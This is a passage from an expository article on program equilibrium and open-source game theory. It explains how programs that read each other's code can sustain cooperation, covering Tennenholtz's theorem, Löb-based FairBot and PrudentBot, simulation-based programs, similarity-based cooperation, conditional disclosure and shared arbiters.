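| **Alice: same-text program** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: always cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice: always defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If only these three programs are available, Alice does at least as well with the same-text program as with either of the others, whatever Bob submits. It is still an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, because neither can gain by switching alone.

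The idea also works without computers. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, hiring a flexible lawyer works like submitting the same-text program.

Before Tennenholtz, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had written about such programs in the 1980s, and Ariel Rubinstein had covered them in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz credits Howard and Peter Danielson with earlier discussions of "I will cooperate if you will" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His paper made the rule precise and extended it to other games.

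### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's theorem applies to every base game with finitely many players and actions. If a combination of strategies, whether fixed actions or independent randomisation, gives every player at least their security level, some program equilibrium produces it.

To prove this, he writes the chosen outcome into a single program, along with a punishment for each player, and has everyone submit that program. Each copy compares the other programs' text with its own. If they all match, it plays its owner's part in the chosen outcome. If one player's text is different, the remaining copies switch to the actions that hold that player down to the security level. A player therefore gains nothing by submitting a different program, which would yield at most the security level. No equilibrium can give a player less than that, because the player could always submit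 a program that ignores the others and plays the strategy that guarantees the security level.

In the pub game, the security level is 22/3, or about 7.3. Suppose the shared program sends both friends to the Xavier, where Alice gets 20 and Bob gets 10. If Bob submits a different program, Alice's copy sends her to the Xavier with probability 19/27 and to the Yggdrasil otherwise. Bob then can't average more than 22/3, so he does better by submitting the shared program and getting 10.

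Meeting at either pub was already an equilibrium without programs. Flipping a coin to decide where to meet would give each friend an average of 15, but Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this, because the theorem requires the players to randomise independently, and friends who do that will sometimes miss each other. For both to do equally well, Bob must choose the Yggdrasil with the same probability *p* that Alice chooses the Xavier. Each then expects 1 + 28*p* − 27*p*², which is highest at *p* = 14/27, where it equals 223/27, or about 8.3.

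A coin flip makes the friends' choices *correlated*, meaning that where Alice goes is statistically linked to where Bob goes. The *commitment folk theorem* of Kalai and colleagues covers correlated outcomes too. For any finite two-player game, they construct one set of commitment devices whose equilibria produce every pair of payoffs that the players could reach with a joint lottery over outcomes and that gives each of them at least their security level. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to use them and play the base game.

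In their proof, each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both submit the same lottery, the device adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. If they submit different lotteries, both play their fallback actions.

Suppose Alice and Bob both name the coin flip, with a remainder below one half meaning the Xavier. If Alice picks 0.8 and Bob picks 0.5, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so they meet at the Xavier. Neither can influence the result, because as long as one of them picks uniformly at random, the remainder is uniformly random whatever the other picks. Alice can't gain by naming a different lottery either. Bob has chosen his fallback at random, with probabilities that hold her expected payoff to at most 22/3, or about 7.3, and she would give up 15 to get it.

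In the pub game, the friends would follow a public coin flip even without commitments, since neither gains by going to the other pub alone. Kalai and colleagues also describe a game in which the players would not. Two players can each fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Fighting is dominant, so the loser of a coin flip would fight anyway. With a commitment device, the players can flip for the prize and average 5 each, because both commit before learning the result, and if either refuses to join, the other will fight. If they randomised independently, the highest equal payoff they could average is 3⅛ each.

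The full theorem needs infinitely many devices except in a narrow class of games. A finite set is enough for lotteries whose probabilities are all multiples of some fraction 1/*n*, so a coin flip needs only a small set. Kalai and colleagues also extend the result to more than two players, provided the players who punish a deviator can correlate their actions. Correlation can matter because a coordinated group can sometimes hold a player to a lower payoff than the same people could by randomising separately.

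### More equilibria, and still no way to choose

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, neither theorem determines which equilibrium the players will reach, and the new devices can make it harder to settle on one. In the pub game, they increase the number of equilibria from three to infinitely many, including lotteries that favour the Xavier to any degree.

Some of the new equilibria are bad. In one, both friends name a lottery that sends each alone to their own favourite pub with probability 7/13 and otherwise flips a coin for where they meet, which gives each an average of 8. Both would do far better with the coin flip alone, but if each expects the other to name the bad lottery, neither gains by naming anything else, because doing so would lower their average to 22/3.

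If Alice submits the program that specifies the Xavier and Bob submits the one that specifies the Yggdrasil, the texts differ, so each program punishes the other player by randomizing with the same probabilities as in the game's random equilibrium. Each friend then averages 22/3, no more than they would get in that equilibrium without the ability to commit.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a buyer and a seller who must both sign the same contract from an estate agent's large, possibly infinite, stock. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without communicating, but think that parties who can talk are fairly likely to settle on one, as people do in practice. Talking helps less when each side holds out for its favourite, as the states in Fearon's model of treaties do.

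Correlated play may make the choice a little easier because it lets the friends be treated equally without leaving both worse off. If they could only randomise independently, equal treatment would give each at most 8.3, less than the 10 each would get by meeting at the pub they like less. The coin flip treats them equally, and no other outcome is better for both. Equality was also one of the few focal points that held up in experiments where players' interests conflicted.

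### What the parties must be able to see

Alice's commitment can influence Bob's only if his program can read it. The program she shows must also be the one she runs, since otherwise she could show a cooperative program and defect.

Some information has to stay hidden, though. In the construction of Kalai and colleagues, the devices use both numbers to draw the outcome, but Bob must pick his number without seeing Alice's, since otherwise he could pick one that makes the pub the outcome. Even his device must not have access to her fallback. If it did, it could send him to the other pub and hold her to at most 2 instead of 22/3. In Tennenholtz's version, a program outputs probabilities and the random draw comes afterwards, so reading the program doesn't reveal the result.

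Each friend could write 1 or 2 and hide it in a sealed envelope, after agreeing to meet at the Xavier if the numbers match and at the Yggdrasil if they don't. Either friend can guarantee an even chance of each pub by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability. Kalai and colleagues also give a version without envelopes, in which each party openly submits a large integer that is the product of two or three primes. Only the person who constructed the integer can practically tell whether it has two prime factors or three, and they can easily prove it later by revealing the factors.

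*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that learn only part of what the others contain. Each program receives a *belief*, a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. At one extreme, the belief identifies the opponent exactly, and the result is Tennenholtz's program game. At the other, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

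Alice has *undetectable deviations* if she can always change what her program does without changing what Bob sees. More exactly, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any action she might want, there must be another program that looks the same to Bob and takes that action when it receives that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, then among equilibria in which nobody randomises, program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the base game's Nash equilibria.

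Suppose two programs form an equilibrium, but Alice would prefer a different action given what Bob's program does. She can replace her program with a look-alike that takes the action she prefers. Bob's program receives the same belief and acts as before, so she gains, which contradicts the assumption that the programs were in equilibrium. Alice's and Bob's original actions must therefore be best replies to each other in the base game. Conversely, any equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when both players use programs that play those actions regardless of what they read.

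This eliminates cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both ways of meeting remain possible in the pub game. So the parties need to be able to inspect each other's commitments when someone would be tempted to break the agreement, but much less when the only difficulty is choosing which agreement to make.

If Bob can only try Alice's program on a set of test cases, she can submit one that cooperates on all of them and defects on everything else, and his tests won't reveal the defection. Testing protects him only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test.

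#### Experiments with partial transparency

The theorem doesn't cover cases in which players can hide some changes but not others. Duclaux and colleagues explored these with a set of eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the available information removes. They used two kinds of information, one based on how similarly the programs behave and the other on how similar their code is. Each program also had a level of caution, and it cooperated only if it assigned at least that probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

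For every combination, the researchers computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. In one series with caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

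At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In every run, the survivors included a program that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate with it. When the researchers added two programs, one designed to defect against that program, 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation.

The exact thresholds depend on the programs the researchers chose and on the rule that turned beliefs into actions. The results for some pairings also depend on an unsolved mathematical question about how long certain proofs must be. If the main analysis assumes the wrong answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but no longer through a single threshold.

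The simulations also provide little evidence about how agents choose between rival agreements, because the populations had to find cooperation but had no competing versions of it to choose from. The programs never randomize between actions, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection, and no program requires the other to cooperate more often than it does itself.

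### When the parties have private information

So far both players have known all the payoffs. When they don't, a player's choice of commitment can carry information. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a treasure buried at Alice's home, at Bob's home or at a third place, with equal probability. Each player knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. If they can't communicate, they succeed at most two times in three.

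Each player can now submit one of two devices. A stubborn device stays at home. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if both devices are flexible. If each player submits the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their home, they always meet at the treasure.

Alice and Bob both want to find the treasure, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider parties who have something to lose by being open. In their example, adapted from work on the causes of war, country A offers to split a territory with country B, which can accept or fight. A doesn't know whether B is strong or weak.

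To see how this leads to war, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. A weak B wins with probability 0.3, so it expects 0.2 from fighting. A strong B wins with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.7. A thinks B is weak with probability 0.9. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and a strong one fights, and A expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. An offer of 0.7 would guarantee peace but leave A with only 0.3. So A makes the low offer, and if B is strong, they fight and lose a total of 0.2 in value.

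B could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. The weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and attacking the wrong one would hurt A more than attacking the right one would help it. A therefore won't attack while it has to guess, but it would if it knew the location. A strong B keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

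A device that makes disclosure conditional can prevent this. B commits to admit the inspectors only if A's device commits A to leave the weak point alone and give B a particular share, say 0.2 if B is weak and 0.75 if B is strong. A strong B then gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, a weak B gets the same as before, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.745.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for commitments of this kind. The parties can reach any payoffs that would be available if they pooled their information, as long as each expects at least their security level given what they privately know. In the proof, each party submits an agreed device, which shares its owner's information with everyone else who submitted it and then plays the agreed actions. If one party submits something else, the others' devices share information only among themselves and punish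 the deviator.

Disclosure has to be verifiable for this to work. If B could merely claim to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and take 0.75. Françoise Forges proved an earlier folk theorem in 2013 for parties who can commit but can't prove what they know. In her setting, an agreement must give nobody a reason to lie, and in some games no efficient agreement meets that condition. Inspectors make the condition unnecessary because a weak B can't pass as strong.

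When programs read each other, a party may reveal its secrets along with its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate pieces of code and showing only the strategy. They also describe AI agents that place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other fully but report only what the commitments allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything else.

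## Programs that cooperate without being identical

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the same-text program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but Bob's version has one extra space. The texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2, although both wanted to cooperate. The same happens if they write the program in different programming languages. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

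Alice could give her program a list of other program texts to accept, but she would have to think of every suitable one in advance. She could also have her program run Bob's and copy its move. If Bob's program does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. Researchers have found two main ways to avoid this. One is to have the program prove something about the other program instead of running it, and the other is to make sure that the chain of runs ends.

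### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to prove statements about programs. If everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

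It is less clear what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation is consistent with their code, but mutual defection seems to be too. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ *A* for "the axioms prove *A*", and □*A* for the statement, within arithmetic, that a proof of *A* exists. Löb's theorem is:

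if ⊢ (□*A* → *A*), then ⊢ *A*.

In words, if the axioms prove that *A* would be true if it had a proof, then they prove *A* itself. The axioms can't prove in general that whatever has a proof is true, though one expects it to be. They can prove this only for statements that they can prove anyway.

Now let *A* be "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and *B* be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's".

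1. Alice's program cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, so □*B* → *A*. Bob's cooperates if there is a proof of *A*, so □*A* → *B*. The axioms prove both statements, because they follow directly from the code.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would provide a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
3. By step 1, those two proofs would make both programs cooperate. The axioms therefore prove □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
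4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove *A* ∧ *B*.

The proof that each program is looking for therefore exists, so both programs cooperate. This works even if the programs have different text. They can be written in different languages, and can even use different axioms if those axioms have enough in common.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* offers a more intuitive version, based on a suggestion by James Payor. A player *betrays* another by defecting even though there is a proof that the other will cooperate. Call a player fair if they cooperate exactly when there is a proof that the other won't betray them. Suppose Alice is fair and there is a proof that Bob cooperates with her. Then there is also a proof that he doesn't betray her, so she cooperates. So a fair Alice never betrays anyone. If Bob is fair too, he can prove this from her program, so he cooperates, and she cooperates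 for the same reason. This argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, but showing that the new definition of fairness is equivalent to the original one does.

### Exploiting unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 2 against a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by spreading it.

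Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and another proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests, and PrudentBot reaches mutual cooperation with each of them.

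PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms for the second test. To prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, it has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof that the defector cooperates fails. That search would succeed if the axioms were inconsistent, because inconsistent axioms prove everything. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds the consistency of arithmetic as an assumption.

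A program needs the test against a third program to cooperate with FairBot while exploiting an unconditional cooperator. Both can provably cooperate with the program, so if its decision depends only on what it can prove about how others treat it, it can't tell them apart.

No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues think such spiteful opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of optimality that excludes these opponents.

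### When the search for proofs has a limit

No general procedure can determine whether a statement has a proof, so a working FairBot must limit its search. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. With a high enough limit, two FairBots still cooperate. Löb's argument avoids a regress in which Alice's proof would have to contain Bob's, which would have to contain Alice's, and so on.

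Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The paper compares it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If CUPOD can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

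Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when the limit on proof length is high enough, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so the bounded version of Löb's argument implies that such a proof exists. By the same argument, two copies of DUPOC cooperate, because each looks for a proof of cooperation.

The outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD was an open problem until 2026, when Duclaux and colleagues solved it for programs with the same limit. They used a proof system that treats the names "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping the names throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and the statement one program tries to prove into the statement the other tries to prove, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail.

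If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so DUPOC would have proved a false statement, that CUPOD cooperates. Both searches must fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the search limit. With the standard payoffs, DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, but neither statement has a proof short enough to find. The researchers checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the argument applies only to their proof system.

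Some other pairings remain unsolved because one program would have to prove that another's search fails. Such a proof may be longer than the limit on that search, and nobody knows by how much. This affects versions of PrudentBot with limited searches, because PrudentBot's second test requires this kind of proof.

These programs are also impractical. The simplest versions try every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with the limit. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for provers that search more cleverly. Barasz and colleagues conclude only that this kind of cooperation is possible in principle, since it also requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code.

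### Cooperating by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a much simpler program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it runs the other player's program to see how that program would play against it, then makes the same move. It resembles *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

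If Alice and Bob both submit this program, Alice's may run Bob's, which may run Alice's again, until one of the runs cooperates outright. Every earlier run copies that move, so both programs are certain to cooperate. Each run ends the chain with probability *e*, so the expected number of runs, including the first, is

*e* + 2(1 − *e*)*e* + 3(1 − *e*)²*e* + … = 1/*e*.

With *e* at 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average.

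To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits the simulating program and Alice submits one that cooperates with it with probability *c*. Her program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave differently in the two. Bob's program therefore cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*c*. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's payoff is 1, plus 2 if Bob cooperates, minus 1 if she does. Her expected payoff is

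1 + 2[*e* + (1 − *e*)*c*] − *c* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*c*.

When *e* is below one half, Alice's expected payoff rises with *c*, so she does best by always cooperating, which gives her 2. When *e* is exactly one half, she gets 2 whatever she does. When *e* is above one half, she gains by defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when *e* is above zero and at most one half, and Alice and Bob can choose different values in that range.

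Unlike FairBot, the simulating program is slightly exploitable. Against a constant defector it averages 1 − *e* instead of 1. Lowering *e* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that payoff from 0.9 to 0.99 but increases the expected length of a chain from 10 runs to 100. Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Its practical advantage is that it only has to run the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but one can still run it.

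### Why a third player causes trouble

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each run starts 2(1 − *e*) new runs on average, or 1.8 when *e* is 0.1. After ten generations, the newest generation contains about 357 runs on average, and the process may never end.

Each program could instead simulate one of the others at random, but then it may not be able to tell whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, with names added here, Bob and Carol can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Alice can leave the points alone or move 3 between Bob and Carol in either direction. If Bob and Carol cooperate and Alice doesn't interfere, everyone gets 6. If Bob defects and nobody responds, he gets 11. To hold him below 6, Carol has to defect too and Alice has to take points from him, which leaves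 him with 5. But if Alice's program simulates only Bob's and finds that it defects, she can't tell whether Bob started it or his program was punishing Carol for a defection it found when simulating hers.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*. If there are none, it makes its opening move. If there are *T*, it simulates all the programs on shortened lists with counts from 0 to *T* − 1. The results resemble the history of a repeated game, so the program can identify which program defected first and respond. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process is certain to end. Many simulations are duplicates, and unless programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time is infinite for small values of *e*.

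With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by a joint lottery and that give everyone more than their security level. Without shared random numbers, some agreements fail. In another of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability three quarters, and within each simulated history it either always defects or never does. The other pirates' programs detect defection in at most three quarters of their simulations, independently of each other and of what he actually does. As a result, they sometimes punish him when he has cooperated, and sometimes only one of them hires a lawyer when two are needed. He averages 10.75 if they respond with lawyers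 and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, both more than the 10 he would get if everyone cooperated.

The researchers prove that simulation-based programs cannot sustain every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem without shared random numbers. But in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, the programs don't need these numbers for outcomes that don't require a joint lottery. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game with Alice, Bob and Carol are both games of this kind.

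### Programs that see only how similar they are

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same position would reach the same decision, so each should cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues turned a version of this argument from similarity into a game. Each player submits a program that receives only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are.

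In their simplest example, each program has a threshold and cooperates if the difference reported to it is at most that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If Alice's threshold is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so Alice's program cooperates if its noise is at most 0.25, and Bob's cooperates if its noise is at most 0.5. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate.

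Suppose Alice lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.9. The gap is then 0.1, so she cooperates with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.9. Alice gains 0.2 by defecting more often, but Bob's extra defections lower her payoff by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With the standard payoffs, her total is unchanged. If mutual cooperation were worth more than 2, with the other payoffs adjusted to match, her total would fall. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose a threshold of 1. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose any other threshold between 0 and 1, or for each to choose any threshold of 0 or lower, which makes the programs defect even against exact copies. The players have to choose the same threshold to cooperate in equilibrium, but both prefer 1, so this is closer to a Stag Hunt than to the pub game.

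With a suitable measure of difference, similarity can sustain any outcome that is better for each player than their security level, including lopsided ones. Natural measures allow fewer outcomes. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, an equilibrium must give both players equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both. The game has to be symmetric, and each player's action has to contribute a fixed amount to each payoff. The measure has to treat the players alike, assign the lowest differences to copies, and give little information about programs that are very different. Under these conditions, a player who is getting less can do better by copying the other's program. This rules out agreements like the one in which Alice cooperates two thirds of the time and Bob always does. The result doesn't apply to the pub game, because Alice's gain from going to the Xavier depends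 on whether Bob is there.

In experiments published in 2023, the researchers tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which networks could cooperate to different degrees. Full mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and full mutual defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but partly unlearned it when they went on to learn best responses to each other. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The results show that this kind of cooperation can survive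 some further training, but only in an artificial game and after initial training that encouraged it.

### Which programs cooperate with one another

These programs would be of limited use if each cooperated only with programs of the same type. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, compared FairBot, PrudentBot, his simulating program and CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. The table combines his results with those for CUPOD and unconditional cooperators.

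| Pairing | What happens |
|---|---|
| FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC with one another | Both cooperate |
| Simulating program with FairBot or CIMCIC | Both cooperate |
| Simulating program with PrudentBot | Both cooperate only if PrudentBot tolerates a chance *e* of cooperation with a constant defector |
| Same-text program with any of these four | Both defect, except that the simulating program still cooperates with probability *e* |
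| Unconditional cooperator with FairBot or the simulating program | Both cooperate |
| Unconditional cooperator with PrudentBot | PrudentBot defects |
| DUPOC (limited FairBot) with CUPOD | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |

FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and therefore the simulating program too. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

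PrudentBot is more demanding. Its original version requires proof that the other program always defects against a constant defector. The simulating program doesn't meet this requirement, since it cooperates with a constant defector with probability *e*. Oesterheld therefore considers a version that accepts a probability of defection of at least *θ*. This version cooperates with the simulating program if *θ* is at most 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0.1, for example, it cooperates when *θ* is 0.9 but defects when *θ* is 0.95.

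Each pair drawn from these four programs forms an equilibrium if *θ* meets this condition and *e* is low enough. In Oesterheld's payoff table, where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and defecting against a cooperator is worth 4, *e* can be as high as 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the standard payoffs used here. He mostly ignores limits on proof length, so his analysis doesn't resolve the open questions about versions of PrudentBot with such limits.

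### When there is no single cooperative move

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice no longer has to guess the exact text of Bob's program, because she can submit FairBot and cooperate with a family of programs she has never seen. The players still need some expectations about each other's programs, since it remains an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always defect, but they have far less to coordinate on.

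This works because both players mean the same thing by "cooperate", which they don't in the pub game. Suppose Alice's program goes to the Xavier if it can prove that Bob's will, Bob's goes to the Yggdrasil if it can prove that Alice's will, and each otherwise randomises as a punishment. Bob's program never goes to the Xavier with certainty, so Alice's can't prove that it will. Bob's fails for the same reason. Both programs therefore randomise, and each friend averages 22/3, as they did when they submitted same-text programs for different pubs.

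Simulation has the same problem because each program needs an opening move. If both programs start with the Xavier and otherwise copy each other, the friends always meet there. If each starts with its owner's favourite, and *e* is 0.1, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 10/19. The two programs run separate simulations, so the friends meet just under half the time and average about 8.3 each. Even Bob would do better if both programs started with the Xavier, since he would get 10.

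Barasz and colleagues recognised this limit. The natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but they don't solve that problem. The researchers expected larger groups to be harder still. They could more easily imagine two programs agreeing to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three programs agreeing how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the same split.

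## Deferring to a shared arbiter

Suppose the two neighbours with the muddy driveway agree on gravel. They still have to pick a contractor, decide which way the surface slopes, and keep it in repair for decades. Bob could quietly have the surface sloped so that rainwater runs onto Alice's side, and Alice could always be away when the drains need clearing. A promise like "if you pay half, I'll pay half" covers neither trick, and the neighbours can't list every trick in advance. Even if each of them makes only ten choices between two options, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, more than a million.

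*Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the AI researcher, describes a different kind of promise, in which each party tells the other, "If you follow Z's advice, so will I." Z is a *shared arbiter*, which can be a person, rule or algorithm. The neighbours might choose a retired surveyor whom both consider honest, neutral and good at the job. Neither of them thought about the slope when they made the agreement, but the agreement still covers it because the surveyor would advise against Bob's version.

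If Alice and Bob both know how the surveyor thinks, each can work out what she would say and act on that without consulting her. This matters most for parties who can barely communicate, since they can't take each new question to a real arbitrator. Ngo calls the idea vague and speculative, and he gives no model of it. The parties also have to settle on the same arbiter, which is itself a coordination problem.

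### When deferring is an equilibrium

The promise is easy to write as a program:

1. Read the other party's program.
2. If it defers to Z on the same terms, do whatever Z would advise at every step.
3. Otherwise, play the fallback.

The second line depends on the other party's program and not on its moves, so the promises aren't circular. The programs can check each other by comparing text or looking for a proof.

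Let *v*₁(Z) be the payoff Alice expects if both parties follow Z, and let *f*₂ be Bob's fallback. If Alice submits some other program, Bob's program plays *f*₂, and she gets whatever her best reply to *f*₂ is worth. She has no reason to refuse as long as

*v*₁(Z) ≥ *u*₁(*a*, *f*₂) for every action *a* that she could take.

The same condition has to hold for Bob with Alice's fallback. When both conditions hold, deferring to Z is a program equilibrium. In a long interaction, *a* stands for a whole plan of action instead of a single move.

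In the pub game, let Z be a fair coin that picks the pub. If both friends follow it, each averages 15. If Alice refuses and Bob's fallback is to go to his own favourite, the Yggdrasil, she gets 2 by sitting alone at the Xavier or 10 by joining him. Since 15 is more than 10, she defers to the coin, and so does Bob.

The result depends on Bob's fallback as well as on the coin. If he would give in and go to the Xavier, Alice could get 20 by refusing, and the arrangement would fail. The harshest fallback would hold her to her security level of about 7.3. Going to his own favourite is a milder threat, but Bob loses little by carrying it out, since he gets 20 if Alice refuses and then joins him.

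### An arbiter that only gives advice

In the pub game, the friends would follow a coin flip even without any commitment. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. An arbiter draws an outcome from a lottery that everyone knows and privately tells each player their part in it. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following the advice when the others follow theirs.

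*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) illustrates this with a game of Chicken (also called hawk-dove), in which each player can insist on getting their way or yield.

| | Bob insists | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Alice yields** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

If the players randomise independently, each insists two times in five and expects a payoff of 5.4. Flipping a public coin to decide who yields raises this to 6. In Aumann's method, the arbiter picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: Alice insists and Bob yields, Bob insists and Alice yields, or both yield. Each player then expects (9 + 3 + 7)/3 = 6⅓.

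Suppose the arbiter tells Alice to yield. Bob is then equally likely to have been told to yield or to insist. Alice expects (3 + 7)/2 = 5 from yielding and (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 from insisting, so she yields. If the arbiter tells her to insist, she knows that Bob will yield, so she insists and gets 9 rather than the 7 she would get by yielding. The method only works if the advice is private. If Alice learned that the arbiter had told both of them to yield, she would insist and get 9.

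Advice of this kind can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defection is dominant there, so the only advice that both players would follow is to defect.

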